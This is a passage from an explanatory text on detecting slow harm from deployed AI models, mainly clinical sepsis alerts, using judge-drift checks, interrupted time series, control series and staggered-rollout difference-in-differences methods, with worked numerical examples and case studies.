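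Replay can also help trace a decline to a part of the system. Suppose the judge passed 90% of notes in January and 80% in December. If December's judge passes only 81% of January's stored notes, the change in the judge accounts for nine of the ten points. To trace the remaining point, engineers can run the scribe on stored conversations with every combination of old and new model, prompt and template. There are eight combinations, and each needs several runs because the wording varies between runs. If the vendor has withdrawn the old model, engineers can test only the four combinations that use the new one.

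Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, show how missing records can prevent this kind of analysis. When they had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. But their software recorded a default verdict whenever it could not read a judge's first answer, and they had not saved the raw answers, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

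A hospital can also continuously monitor the judge for changes, using a fixed set of reference cases that people have already graded. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current judge regrade one of these cases at regular intervals. Changes to the system under test can't affect the reference cases, so if the judge's grades on them move away from the human grades, the judge has changed. One betting test of the kind described earlier monitors the judge's grades on the reference cases, and another monitors the system's live scores. If both tests raise an alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge unless the alarm on the reference cases comes much later.

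Li tested this on chatbot answers and on summaries of online posts. When a newer model silently replaced the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on the answers and 50 of 60 on the summaries, and never attributed it to the system. This was a fairly easy test, because the new judge was more lenient and the live monitor reacts only to falling scores. Giving the judge a stricter prompt was a harder test, because it made the system look worse. The method still correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the answers and all 120 on the summaries.

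These results used 200 reference cases, with one regraded for every five live items. In a simulation with 50 cases, regraded a quarter as often, the method wrongly attributed 48 of 60 changes in the judge to the system. A small reference set can therefore be worse than none if it gives a team false confidence. When the judge and the system change together, the method is designed to attribute the change to the judge, so the team has to check the system again afterwards.

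Fixed cases also go out of date. A judge that still grades last year's notes as it used to may not grade notes on this year's patients well. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* therefore recommends that clinicians also review fresh cases. If a scribe began leaving out instructions about when to seek emergency care, and the judge had no criterion for them, the judge's scores could stay steady on both old and new notes. Only a clinician comparing the notes with the conversations would find the omission.

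## Interrupted time series: comparing outcomes with the earlier trend

An interrupted time series projects the trend in outcomes from before a dated change, such as the launch of a sepsis alert, and compares the projection with what followed. Replaying stored records can find a fault in a model, but it can't show how patients would have fared without the model. Once every hospital uses the model, the best evidence of this is often the hospitals' own earlier outcomes.

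### The regression

Analysts usually fit one straight line before the launch and another after it, using a single equation called a segmented regression:

Y(t) = b0 + b1·t + b2·D(t) + b3·(t − T0)·D(t) + error

Y(t) is the death rate in month t, T0 is the launch date, and D(t) is 0 before launch and 1 after it.

- b0 is the level at the start of the data.
- b1 is the monthly change before launch.
- b2 is the sudden jump at launch.
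- b3 is the change in slope after launch.

The first two terms, continued past T0, are the counterfactual. The estimated effect k months after launch is therefore b2 + b3 × k.

Suppose the twelve hospitals have 24 months of data from before the alert, with a steady death rate of 15.0%. After the alert launches, the rate rises by 0.1 points a month. Then b0 = 15.0, b1 = 0, b2 = 0 and b3 = 0.1. The effect in month twelve is 1.2 points, or twelve deaths. Slow harm shows up in b3 because it is close to zero at launch, whereas a fault that stopped the alerts overnight would show up in b2.

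Many published analyses estimate only a jump. The standard tutorial, *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016), uses Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in public places as its example. The acute heart risks of passive smoking fade quickly, so the tutorial leaves out b3, and it finds an 11% drop in admissions for acute coronary events. Leaving out b3 is reasonable for a smoking ban, but the same model would underestimate a slow harm. With twelve months of data after launch, it would estimate an immediate rise of about 0.45 points at the twelve hospitals, when the true rise has reached 1.2 points and is still growing.

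The tutorial originally printed the last term as b3·t·D(t), without subtracting T0. Lopez Bernal and colleagues' *Corrigendum* (2020) corrected this. Both versions give the same lines, but in the uncorrected one b2 does not measure the jump at launch. For the twelve hospitals, b2 would be −2.4, which a reader could mistake for an immediate benefit of 2.4 points, even though the alert only does harm.

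### When outcomes were already improving

Now suppose the death rate had been falling by 0.1 points a month for two years, reaching 15.0% at launch, and then stopped falling. This gives b1 = −0.1 and b3 = +0.1.

| Trend before launch | Average, 24 months before | Average, 12 months after | Month 12, projected | Month 12, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 15.00% | 15.65% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| Falling | 16.15% | 15.00% | 13.8% | 15.0% |

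In the second row, a before-and-after comparison shows an improvement of 1.15 points, yet twelve more patients die in month twelve than projected, the same as in the first row. Wilder and Zhou warn that before-and-after comparisons can mislead in this way.

Something similar may have happened to costs at a hospital that introduced an AI system for sepsis. *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* found that the average cost per patient was already falling by €129 a quarter before launch, probably because the hospital had been improving its sepsis care since 2006. Costs dropped by about €1,550 immediately after launch, a borderline result, and the slope changed by +€116 a quarter, which would mean the earlier decline had almost stopped. But the change in slope could easily be chance (p = 0.39), so the data can't show whether the decline continued.

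The projection is also an assumption. If sepsis mortality kept falling by 0.1 points a month, it would reach 3% ten years after launch, which nobody would expect. The decline has to level off at some point, and if that was going to happen at 15.0% anyway, the alert did no harm. Cho (2026), in *Let Time Tell*, points out that many curves can fit the earlier data equally well and then diverge. The usual method fits one shape, and its uncertainty intervals don't account for the others. Cho's alternative, Gaussian process regression, includes all the reasonably smooth curves that fit the earlier data, so its intervals widen as the projection gets further from launch. It doesn't correct for other changes after launch, which become more likely the longer the follow-up. Cho therefore considers shorter periods more credible, but they may not reveal a slow harm.

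### Too few months

With 24 months of data before launch and 12 after, the 95% interval for b3 at the twelve hospitals would be roughly −0.1 to +0.3. The hospitals would need about 45 months after launch for an 80% chance of detecting the change in slope, and by then there would have been more than 1,000 extra deaths. With five years of data before launch, they would need only 24 months after it, about as long as with the simpler slope test, which doesn't account for the earlier trend. But a long history helps only if the earlier trend was stable, and Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise plotting the data to check.

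Rules of thumb for the number of observations vary widely. *Evaluating the impact of the National Health Insurance Fund oncology benefits package*, a study of cancer treatment in Nairobi, cites one minimum of three observations on each side of the change and another of 50 observations in total. At the twelve hospitals, three months on each side would give a standard error eleven times as large as the slope. Fifty months, split evenly, would give about a 60% chance of detecting the slope.

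Estimates from real data can be very uncertain. *Impact of physician shift work implementation on mortality and length of stay* followed an emergency and critical care centre for 15 months after it introduced shifts for doctors. The slope of in-hospital mortality changed by +0.19 points a month, nearly twice the harm in the invented example, but the interval ran from −0.08 to +0.46, so the true effect could have been anything from a slight improvement to serious harm.

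### Seasons and autocorrelation

If sepsis mortality is 14% every July and 16% every January, an alert launched in July will seem to have added two percentage points by January. Analysts can adjust for season by including a term for each calendar month or fitting a repeating wave, but both methods need several years of data to work well. In the smoking example, adjusting for season and for the extra variability in the counts barely changed the estimate but widened the 95% interval from a fall of 7.5–13.6% to one of 4.7–16.1%.

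Autocorrelation, where one bad month tends to follow another, is common too. *Comparison of statistical methods used to meta-analyse results* examined 282 published series and found a median autocorrelation of 0.22, with a quarter of the series above 0.48. In a long series, the true standard errors would be about 25% larger than those from ordinary regression at an autocorrelation of 0.22, and about 70% larger at 0.48. Lopez Bernal and colleagues say that little autocorrelation usually remains after adjusting for season, but that analysts should always check.

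*Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies* reviewed 149 studies of medicine use. Of these, 108 mentioned autocorrelation and 60 mentioned seasonality, but only 14 considered both and also whether the series was stable over the long run.

### Launch dates that mislead

A phased launch can make sudden harm look gradual. Suppose the alert raises the death rate by 1.2 points as soon as a hospital switches it on, and one of the twelve hospitals switches it on each month. The combined death rate then climbs by 0.1 points a month to 16.2%, as it would if all twelve had launched together and the harm had built up gradually. Analysts can avoid this confusion by counting months from each hospital's launch.

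Another event on the launch date is harder to deal with. At the English trust that switched on its alert in the month of the new sepsis coding guidance, D(t) would be the same for both changes, so more data from that trust alone could not separate their effects. The launch can also change which patients the hospital counts. *Effectiveness and Cost Analysis of Implementation of Tele-ICU*, a study of remote support for intensive care, notes that hospitals might respond by moving critically ill patients from general wards into intensive care, so it adjusts for patients' characteristics.

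According to Lopez Bernal and colleagues, one strength of the design is that the earlier trend normally includes slow changes, such as an ageing population. This is less reassuring when the suspected harm is also slow, because a change in the rate of ageing could look like an effect of the model. If ageing added 0.05 points a month before launch and 0.15 points afterwards, b3 would be 0.1 even if the alert had no effect.

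Drift may also begin long after launch. Suppose the alert is harmless for a year and the death rate then rises by 0.1 points a month for another year. A regression with its break at launch would show an immediate benefit of about 0.34 points, followed by a rise of 0.05 points a month, half the true rate. Moving the break to month twelve would fix this, but an analyst who tries many dates and keeps the one with the most striking result will often find harm where there is only noise. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend deciding on the expected pattern, including any delay, before looking at the outcomes. For a model, the analyst could choose the break date from a separate record, such as the month when nurses' responses to the alert began to fall.

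*Discrepancies in reporting of study design and analysis methods* compared 44 study protocols with the published results and found that many of the protocols had not specified which measure of effect would be used. A team that has not specified a measure could report the jump if it looked favourable and say little about the slope.

### Control series

A control series tracks the same outcome at sites or in patients without the model. According to *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026), it must be affected by the other events that could distort the comparison, but not by the model.

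Suppose comparable hospitals without the alert also see their death rate rise after the launch date, by 0.07 points a month. The gap between the two groups grows by only 0.03 points a month and reaches 0.36 points by month twelve, so the alert accounts for about four of the twelve additional deaths. But subtracting one series from the other combines the noise in both. With equally large groups, the analysis would need about 37 months on each side of the launch instead of 29. It would need fewer if the hospitals share many of the same ups and downs, such as a bad flu season, because the subtraction removes them.

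*Are We in Control?* (Manca, Mackay and Lewsey, 2026) compared ways of using a control series, with simulations based on a Scottish pilot in which police carried naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Glasgow was the pilot area and Edinburgh was the control. Analysing the difference between the two series was among the most reliable methods. Adding a flexible curve for time made it more robust when the two areas had different underlying trends. This helps because tests often failed to detect such differences. But the simulated policy had only a sudden effect. A curve flexible enough to absorb a diverging trend could also absorb a slow harm, so these findings may not apply to a model that gets worse gradually.

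Finding a good control takes some judgement. *Association between the 2012 Health and Social Care Act and specialist visits* examines a reform that applied only to England, so the team considered the other three nations of the United Kingdom as controls. Northern Ireland had no equivalent data, and Scotland's earlier figures were more stable than those of Wales, so they used Scotland and reported the comparison with Wales separately. The control can also be another group of patients at the same hospitals. Honeyford and colleagues ran their regression on a separate control cohort as well as on the patients at risk of sepsis.

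*Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) describes a triple-difference design, which adds a second control group. A hospital might compare outcomes for sepsis patients and hip fracture patients, then check whether the gap between them changed more at hospitals with the alert than at those without it.

### Negative-control outcomes

A negative-control outcome is one that the model cannot affect. It is useful only if the suspected confounder does affect it, and *Identifiability and partial identification under spatial confounding in additive risk models* (2026) includes this condition in the definition. If deaths after hip fracture start rising at the same time as deaths from sepsis, the hospitals should suspect staffing or some other shared cause.

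A steady hip-fracture rate would be some evidence that staffing isn't the cause, but it wouldn't rule out a change in how coders record sepsis, because that wouldn't affect hip fractures. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026), a paper about experiments on simulated people, warns more generally that a control outcome only weakly related to the confounder makes the bias look smaller than it is.

It can also be hard to find an outcome that the model can't affect. If false alarms draw nurses away from other patients, the sepsis alert could cause deaths after hip fracture too. Both rates would rise, and the hospitals would wrongly conclude that the alert wasn't the cause. Deaths on a ward that never receives the alerts would be a safer choice, provided its nurses don't also cover the wards that do.

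### False launch dates

Analysts can test their method by pretending the model launched earlier than it did. They run the same regression on data from before the real launch, when the model had no effect. If several false dates produce slope changes as large as the one at the real launch, that change is not good evidence of harm.

*Interrupted Time Series Analysis Of Count Data With Nuisance Interruptions* (2026) uses false dates in this way and adds a similar test for the variables an analyst adjusts for. The test treats each variable in turn as the outcome. For example, if recorded kidney failure jumps when the alert is launched, the alert may have caused the jump, and adjusting for kidney failure could hide harm.

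These tests can reveal a projection that was unreliable all along. They can't detect an event that happened on the real launch date, and they are unlikely to detect anything if the history is short.

Withdrawing the model gives another date at which to look for a change in outcomes. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* divides deaths after surgery into periods before, during and after the use of a model that predicts them. The team also ran the model on past patients to follow the high-risk group in all three periods. They had to fill in some missing values for the earlier patients, and they treat the analysis as exploratory.

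### Synthetic controls and structural time series

When no single site without the model resembles the sites with it, a synthetic control can stand in. This is a mix of sites without the model, weighted to match the treated sites' history. If hospital A has a death rate of 14% and hospital B 17%, two parts A to one part B gives 15%, the same as the twelve hospitals. If a year later A is at 14.6% and B at 17.3%, the mix is at 15.5%. If the twelve hospitals are then at 16.2%, the estimated effect of the alert is an increase of 0.7 percentage points. A real analysis would match many months of data, because almost any two hospitals can be mixed to match a single figure.

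Bayesian structural time series combine a projection with other predictors. The model splits the outcome into parts:

Y(t) = trend(t) + season(t) + β·x(t) + error

The trend has a level and a slope, and both can shift a little each month. The predictors, x, can be control sites or patients' characteristics. The analyst fits the statistical model to the data from before launch, usually with a prior that sets the effect of most predictors to zero unless the data support them. The analyst then uses the fitted model to simulate thousands of possible continuations of those data. The gaps between these and the actual outcomes give the estimated effect and a range around it.

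The predictors must be unaffected by the AI model, for the same reason as in risk adjustment. Because the slope can change, the predicted range widens with time. This more accurately reflects what past data can predict, but after a year or two the effect of a slow harm may still fall well within the range.

### A sepsis model in San Diego

Boussina and colleagues used this method to evaluate COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis alert. They studied 5,065 patients from January 2021 to early December 2022 and 1,152 in the five months after launch. The predictors included age, sex, other illnesses, how ill patients were when sepsis began, COVID-19 status, which department they attended and how busy it was.

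| | Before | Projected without the alert | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Worsening of organ-failure score over 72 hours | 3.71 | 3.71 | 3.56 |

The 95% interval for the reduction in mortality is 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points, and the central estimate corresponds to 22 additional survivors. The improvement in care is more convincing than the fall in deaths because it barely depends on the projection. It also supports the view that the alert changed treatment.

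The projected rise in deaths is harder to assess. The five months after launch ran from December to April, when sepsis outcomes tend to be worse, so some increase was to be expected. But the earlier data covered only two such seasons, one of them only partly, and both included large waves of COVID-19. The team adjusted for infection, but not for all the other conditions of those winters.

The alert may also have changed who counted as a sepsis patient. The definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, both of which an alert can prompt. The departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis patients a day before launch and 7.9 after it, which adds up to roughly 110 more than expected over the five months. If all of these extra patients had mild cases and survived, mortality among the rest would have been about 10.5%, slightly higher than before launch. Extra mild cases probably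 don't explain the whole fall in mortality, since winter could account for the increase in patients, who were about as ill as before on several measures. Counting deaths among everyone with a suspected infection would still have been useful.

Preparation began six months before the launch, with training sessions, surveys of nurses and a silent trial in which doctors reviewed the model's output. If this improved care before December, it would have affected the trend used for the projection. Staff continued to get feedback and education after the launch, so the estimate measures the effect of the whole programme, not the software alone. The team says that no other quality improvement project was under way.

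Care improved at both hospitals, but mortality fell significantly only at the one that serves many disadvantaged patients, not at the one that takes the most complex cases. Chance could explain this difference, because each site had only a few hundred patients after launch. Patients also got antibiotics sooner when nurses said they would notify a doctor than when nurses suspected no infection. This is weak evidence that the alert helped, because nurses would notify a doctor about the patients who most obviously needed treatment.

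The study gives some evidence that the programme helped at first, but little about whether it caused slow harm. Nurses' responses were steady over the five months, though five months is too short to estimate a change in slope.

### An AI writing tool on a petition platform

In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) applied several of these methods to a case outside medicine, the launch of a tool on the petition website Change.org that drafts petitions from a short description. The company tested the tool on some users in the United States, Britain and Canada from April 2023, launched it fully there in October, and brought it to Australia in late December. Australia could therefore serve as a control for the eleven weeks between the two launches.

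The main analysis used difference-in-differences, which is the change over time in the countries with the tool minus the change in Australia.

| Method | Comparison | Text of petitions | Success of petitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted time series | Each group's own trend before April 2023 | Slopes rose in countries with the tool, less so in Australia | Slopes rose slightly in both groups |
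| Difference-in-differences | Australia, October to December 2023 | Typical petition 54 words longer | Share with a comment within 30 days 2.5 points lower (−6.4 to +1.3) |
| Synthetic control | Mix of Australia, New Zealand and India | Longer and more complex | Lower, by similar amounts |

Petitions showed the same upturn in success in Australia, where nobody had the tool, which suggests another cause. An analyst with only the time series from the countries with the tool might have concluded that the tool was making petitions more successful. The time series had to start from the April test, because the team didn't know who had access during the six months that followed.

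To check the comparison with Australia, Corpus and colleagues confirmed that the earlier trends were similar and that a false launch date in October 2022 produced no significant effects. New Zealand and India had different earlier trends, so the team used them only in the synthetic control. The team also used a Bayesian structural time series to test whether the tool had attracted additional people, who might have written worse petitions. The estimate was 354 fewer writers, with a range from 2,167 fewer to 1,263 more, so there was no sign of an increase.

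There is fairly strong evidence that the tool did not improve success, but weaker evidence that it reduced it. The fall in comments could be due to chance. The share of petitions that reached ten signatures also fell. That fall was statistically significant in the main analysis, but not when the team calculated the uncertainty by country, and there were only four countries. Anything that affected only Australia in those eleven weeks could also have distorted the result.

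The team also followed people who wrote more than one petition. The odds of getting a comment were 25% lower for the second petition among writers who gained access to the tool in between, 34% lower among those who had it both times, and 17% lower among those who never had it, though the last difference could be due to chance. Second petitions seem to do worse in general, so the drop among people who gained access is weak evidence that the tool did harm.

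## Staggered rollout: using sites that are still waiting as controls

Organisations often switch on a model at a few sites first and at the others later. Until the later sites get the model, they show how outcomes are changing without it, in the same months and under the same guidelines. This comparison isn't possible if every site gets the model on the same date.

### Two groups of hospitals

Suppose six of the twelve hospitals switch on the sepsis alert and six wait. Over the next year, the death rate rises from 15.0% to 16.2% at the hospitals with the alert and from 14.0% to 14.7% at the others. Difference-in-differences subtracts the waiting hospitals' change from the adopters' change, which gives 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 points. The adopters treat 500 sepsis patients a month, so the alert accounts for two or three deaths in month twelve. Comparing the adopters only with their own earlier rate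 would have attributed six deaths to it.

The subtraction depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that without the alert, the average death rate would have changed by the same amount in both groups. If Y(0) is the death rate without the alert,

E[Yₜ(0) − Yₜ₋₁(0) | adopters] = E[Yₜ(0) − Yₜ₋₁(0) | waiting]

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2025) point out in *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time Periods* that the groups' outcome levels can differ, so it doesn't matter that the waiting hospitals started a point lower. Parallel trends could fail, however, if the adopters' patients were ageing faster, because their outcomes could then worsen faster even without the model. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because after launch we can't observe how the adopters' outcomes would have changed had they not adopted the model.

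The assumption also depends on the scale. Suppose the waiting hospitals go from 10% to 12% while the adopters start at 20%. If trends are parallel in percentage points, the adopters would have reached 22% without the alert. If they are parallel in proportion, the adopters would have reached 24%. An actual rate of 23% means harm on the first scale and benefit on the second. Choosing groups with similar starting rates avoids most of this problem.

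The design also assumes that the alert has no effect before it launches. Early preparation, such as the staff training in San Diego, can break this assumption. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021) note in *Revisiting Event Study Designs* that analysts can deal with this by moving the start date back to when preparation began.

### How a common regression can hide growing harm

With many adoption dates, researchers have usually fitted a two-way fixed effects regression:

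Y(i,t) = a(i) + b(t) + τ·D(i,t) + error

Here a(i) is the usual level at site i, b(t) is the change that all sites share in period t, and D(i,t) is 1 once the site has the model. The effect of the model is a single number, τ. With two groups and two periods, τ is exactly the difference-in-differences. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains that τ is no longer as reliable with several periods and adoption dates, even if trends are parallel.

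In a hypothetical example, two equal groups of hospitals are followed over three periods. The early group adopts the alert in period 2, and it causes harm of 1 percentage point in that period and 3 points in the next. The late group adopts the alert in period 3, when it causes harm of 1 point. Without the alert, the rate in both groups would have stayed at 15% throughout.

| Death rate | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
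|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | 15% | 16% | 18% |
| Late group | 15% | 15% | 16% |

Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, showed that τ is a weighted average of all the possible comparisons between two groups and two periods. There are two comparisons here, with equal weight:

- Between periods 1 and 2, the early group's rate rises by 1 while the late group's stays the same. The difference is 1 − 0 = 1.
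- Between periods 2 and 3, the late group adopts and its rate rises by 1. The early group serves as the control, because its use of the alert hasn't changed. But its rate rises by 2 as the harm grows, so the difference is 1 − 2 = −1.

The average of 1 and −1 is zero, so the regression's estimated effect is zero, even though the alert harms patients at every site that uses it, by an average of 1.67 points.

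Borusyak and colleagues call comparisons with sites that already have the treatment "forbidden comparisons". They give the general formula for this layout, where A₂ and A₃ are the effects on the early group in periods 2 and 3, and B₃ is the effect on the late group:

τ = A₂ + ½B₃ − ½A₃

Because of the minus sign, greater long-run harm makes the alert look better. If the early group's harm grew to 5 points instead of 3, the regression would give −1, which would look like a benefit.

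A fading benefit causes the opposite problem. Suppose the alert lowers the death rate by 3 points in a hospital's first period and by 1 in its second. The formula gives −3 − 1.5 + 0.5 = −4, a larger benefit than any hospital had. Something similar seems to have happened in research on how much American households spend out of tax rebates. Spending jumped soon after the rebate arrived and quickly fell back, and the conventional regression gave too much weight to the first week. Borusyak and colleagues reanalysed the data and got first-quarter estimates about half the size of the earlier ones.

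Adding sites that never adopt helps but doesn't solve the problem. If the same example includes a third group of equal size that never gets the alert, the regression returns 1, because it gives half the weight to the harm in each of the other two groups' first period with the alert and none to the early group's later harm of 3.

The regression gives a proper average if each site's effect stays constant over time, even if effects differ between sites. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) describes constant effects as often implausible. Slow harm can't meet this condition because it grows over time.

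### Comparing only with sites that are still waiting

Newer methods leave out the forbidden comparisons. Callaway and Sant'Anna estimate a separate effect for each group of sites that adopted at the same time, in each later period. For sites that adopted in period g, the effect in period t is

ATT(g,t) = E[Yₜ − Y₍g₋₁₎ | adopted in g] − E[Yₜ − Y₍g₋₁₎ | not yet adopted by t]

Both changes are measured from the last period before the group adopted. The analyst then averages these effects to suit the question. For slow harm, averaging by length of exposure is most useful because it shows whether the effect grows.

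In the two-group example, the method correctly estimates a harm of 1 for the early group in period 2. It gives no estimate for period 3, because no group is still waiting by then. If a third group waits throughout, the method recovers all three effects. The average harm is 1 in the first period of exposure and 3 in the second, so the estimates show the harm growing.

Borusyak and colleagues use imputation, which has three steps:

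- Fit the site levels and shared period changes using only observations from before each site adopted.
- Use them to predict what each site's outcome would have been in every later period without the model.
- Subtract the predictions from the actual outcomes and average the differences.

This method uses all the periods before adoption instead of only the last one, which can make it much more precise. In the rebate study, two other modern methods gave intervals 1.5 to 3.5 times as long. The choice of baseline can also change the estimate. Corpus and colleagues found a 2.5-point fall in the share of Change.org petitions with a comment, using the whole period before testing as the baseline. With only the last week before testing as the baseline, the fall was about 5 points in most weeks.

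Either method can also adjust for differences between sites. If sepsis mortality is rising faster where patients are older, for example, the analyst can compare adopters with waiting hospitals whose patients were similar in age before adoption.

### Randomising the order

In a stepped-wedge trial, sites adopt in random order. A rising death rate therefore can't be the reason a hospital gets the alert early, and on average across the possible orders, early and late adopters would have parallel trends without the alert. With only a few sites, the hospitals whose patient populations are ageing fastest can still end up first by chance.

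But randomisation doesn't fix the regression. The traditional model for these trials also has a level for each site, a change for each period and a single effect. If a coin toss had decided which group in the example went first, the two-way regression would still have returned zero.

To allow for growing effects, analysts can replace the single effect with one for each length of exposure:

Y(i,t) = a(i) + b(t) + τ(s) + error

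Here s is the number of periods a site has had the AI model. In the example, the late group's steady rate in period 2 shows that nothing else has changed, so the early group's rise gives τ(1) = 1. Under the statistical model's assumptions, the late group's first-period harm, in period 3, is also 1. That accounts for all of the late group's rise, so the early group's harm after two periods must be 3, which is correct.

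But this answer depends on both groups having the same first-period harm. Suppose the late group's harm is 2 points, so its rate reaches 17%. The regression attributes 1 point of that rise to the alert and 1 to a change affecting every hospital. It then subtracts that supposed change from the early group's rise and estimates a harm of 2 points instead of 3. Borusyak and colleagues warn that regressions can produce long-run estimates in this way when no valid comparison supports them.

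Even in a stepped-wedge trial, the average effect across all lengths of exposure may look harmless when the effect at the longest exposure is serious. The longest exposure also usually has the least data.

### Two clinical rollouts

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, introduced an alert for deteriorating ward patients at 19 hospitals in northern California between August 2016 and February 2019. Nurses at a remote centre reviewed the alerts and contacted hospital staff when necessary. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient crossed the alert threshold after launch with 28,462 in which a patient crossed it but staff received no alert. After adjustment, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the alert (confidence interval 10% to 22%).

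Selecting patients by their score avoids some of the problems with diagnosis codes. But the study was not randomised, and the stays with alerts tended to come later, so the result depends on how well the analysis accounted for other changes over those years. A single average also can't show whether the benefit was growing or fading.

*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians on Serious Illness Conversations Among Patients With Cancer* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) describes a stepped-wedge trial at cancer clinics in Pennsylvania. It tested a model that predicts which patients are likely to die within six months. The researchers randomly assigned eight groups of clinics to four start dates. Once a clinic started, its clinicians received lists of high-risk patients and reminders to talk with them about their goals and wishes. Among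 high-risk patients, the share of visits with a recorded conversation rose from 3.6% to 15.2%.

That is a large effect on what clinicians did, and the random order makes it hard to attribute to a general change in practice. But the trial lasted only 20 weeks, so it could not have detected clinicians starting to tire of the reminders after a year.

### When nobody is left waiting

Slow harm takes time to build up, and as the rollout proceeds, fewer sites are still waiting and can serve as controls. Suppose two of the twelve hospitals switch on the alert every two months. When the last pair is about to start, the first pair has had the alert for ten months. If the harm grows by 0.1 points a month, it averages about 0.95 points in the first pair over months nine and ten.

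To estimate that effect, the analyst compares the first pair with the last pair over those two months, using the year before the rollout as the baseline. Each pair treats only about 333 sepsis patients in two months, so the standard error is about 3 points, roughly three times the effect. Even this comparison ends when the last pair switches on the alert. Keeping a few sites waiting longer would help, but their patients would go without an alert that may be saving lives.

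The estimates at long exposures also come only from the earliest adopters, which may be unusual sites. Suppose the alert causes a constant harm of 3 points at early adopters and 1 point at an equal number of late ones. The average is 2 points in the first period of exposure, when both groups contribute, and 3 points later, when only the early adopters do. The harm seems to grow even though it is constant at every site. Borusyak and colleagues describe how to avoid this by calculating both averages for the same sites.

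Sites often choose their own start dates, too. A hospital might adopt the alert after a quarter in which 17% of its sepsis patients died, up from the usual 15%. If the rate would have returned to 15% anyway but the alert adds 1.2 points, the rate falls to 16.2% and the alert seems to have helped. Economists see a similar pattern in job training, where people's earnings often dip just before they enrol and recover afterwards. Sites that expect to gain the most may also adopt first, a possibility that Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018) discuss in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*. Results from these early sites could then make the model look safer than it will be elsewhere.

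The model can also affect waiting hospitals before they adopt it. If nurses move between hospitals, those who have learned to rely on the alert may be less watchful at a hospital that doesn't have it. Suppose the alert adds 1.2 points at adopting hospitals and, through shared staff, 0.3 points at waiting ones. Difference-in-differences would then estimate the effect as 0.9 points rather than 1.2. Randomising the order of adoption wouldn't prevent this, so it makes sense to treat hospitals that share many staff as one site.

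### How far the trends could differ

Researchers usually check parallel trends by testing whether the groups were already diverging before launch. The test can easily miss a difference large enough to matter. Suppose that before launch the six adopting hospitals were getting worse by 0.1 points a month relative to the six waiting ones, the same rate as the slow harm in the original example. With two years of pre-launch data, the test would have about a one in three chance of detecting that trend.

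Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, ask instead how large the violation would have to be to overturn the result. Let δₜ be the part of the gap between the groups in period t that would have developed without the model, measured from the last period before launch. Parallel trends means that δ is zero after launch. One of their alternatives limits each later change in δ to a multiple, M̄, of the largest change between consecutive periods before launch:

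|δₜ₊₁ − δₜ| ≤ M̄ × (largest earlier change)

Suppose that before launch, the gap never changed by more than 0.2 points from one quarter to the next, and that four quarters after launch, the estimated harm is 1.2 points. If M̄ = 1, the groups could have drifted apart by up to 0.2 points a quarter without the alert, or 0.8 points in total, so the true harm is between 0.4 and 2.0 points. If M̄ = 1.5, the range is 0 to 2.4 points, so we can conclude that the alert caused harm only if the drift without it was less than 1.5 times the largest quarterly change before launch.

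That limit suits sudden disturbances, such as a staffing crisis at one group of hospitals. For gradual changes such as ageing, Rambachan and Roth offer a limit on how much the slope of δ can change from one period to the next:

|(δₜ₊₁ − δₜ) − (δₜ − δₜ₋₁)| ≤ M

Now suppose the gap was widening by a steady 0.1 points a quarter before launch. If M = 0, that trend would have continued exactly, adding 0.4 points over four quarters and leaving 0.8 of the 1.2 as harm from the alert. If M = 0.05, the slope could have changed by up to 0.05 points in each quarter. Each change carries into later quarters, so together they could shift the gap by up to 0.5 points over four quarters, and the harm is between 0.3 and 1.3 points.

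Waiting for more data can weaken this conclusion, because steady harm grows in proportion to time while the uncertainty about the trend grows roughly with the square of time. After eight quarters, the estimate has doubled to 2.4 points, of which the earlier trend explains 0.8, leaving 1.6. But the possible deviation from that trend has grown to 1.8 points, so the range is now −0.2 to 3.4, which includes zero.

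These ranges leave out chance variation. Rambachan and Roth's methods include it, which would make the ranges even wider. The methods also work with the newer staggered estimators. They don't determine which value of M̄ or M is reasonable, but they let readers see how much the conclusion depends on that value. This is more useful than reporting that the groups' earlier trends did not differ significantly.

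### An AI coding mandate at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 at the end of the study.

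The mandate applied to everyone from the same day, so there was no waiting group to compare against, and its direct effect can't be separated from other changes across the company. But developers started using the AI tools at different times, so the team could compare those who had started with those who hadn't. The company had not randomised the start dates, and the estimated effect of adoption depended heavily on the method.

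| Method | Increase in pull requests |
|---|---|
| Each developer's own level, with one company-wide shift at the mandate | 42% |
| Each developer's own level, with a separate change for every month | 22% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 18%, could be chance |
| Borusyak and colleagues | 14%, borderline |

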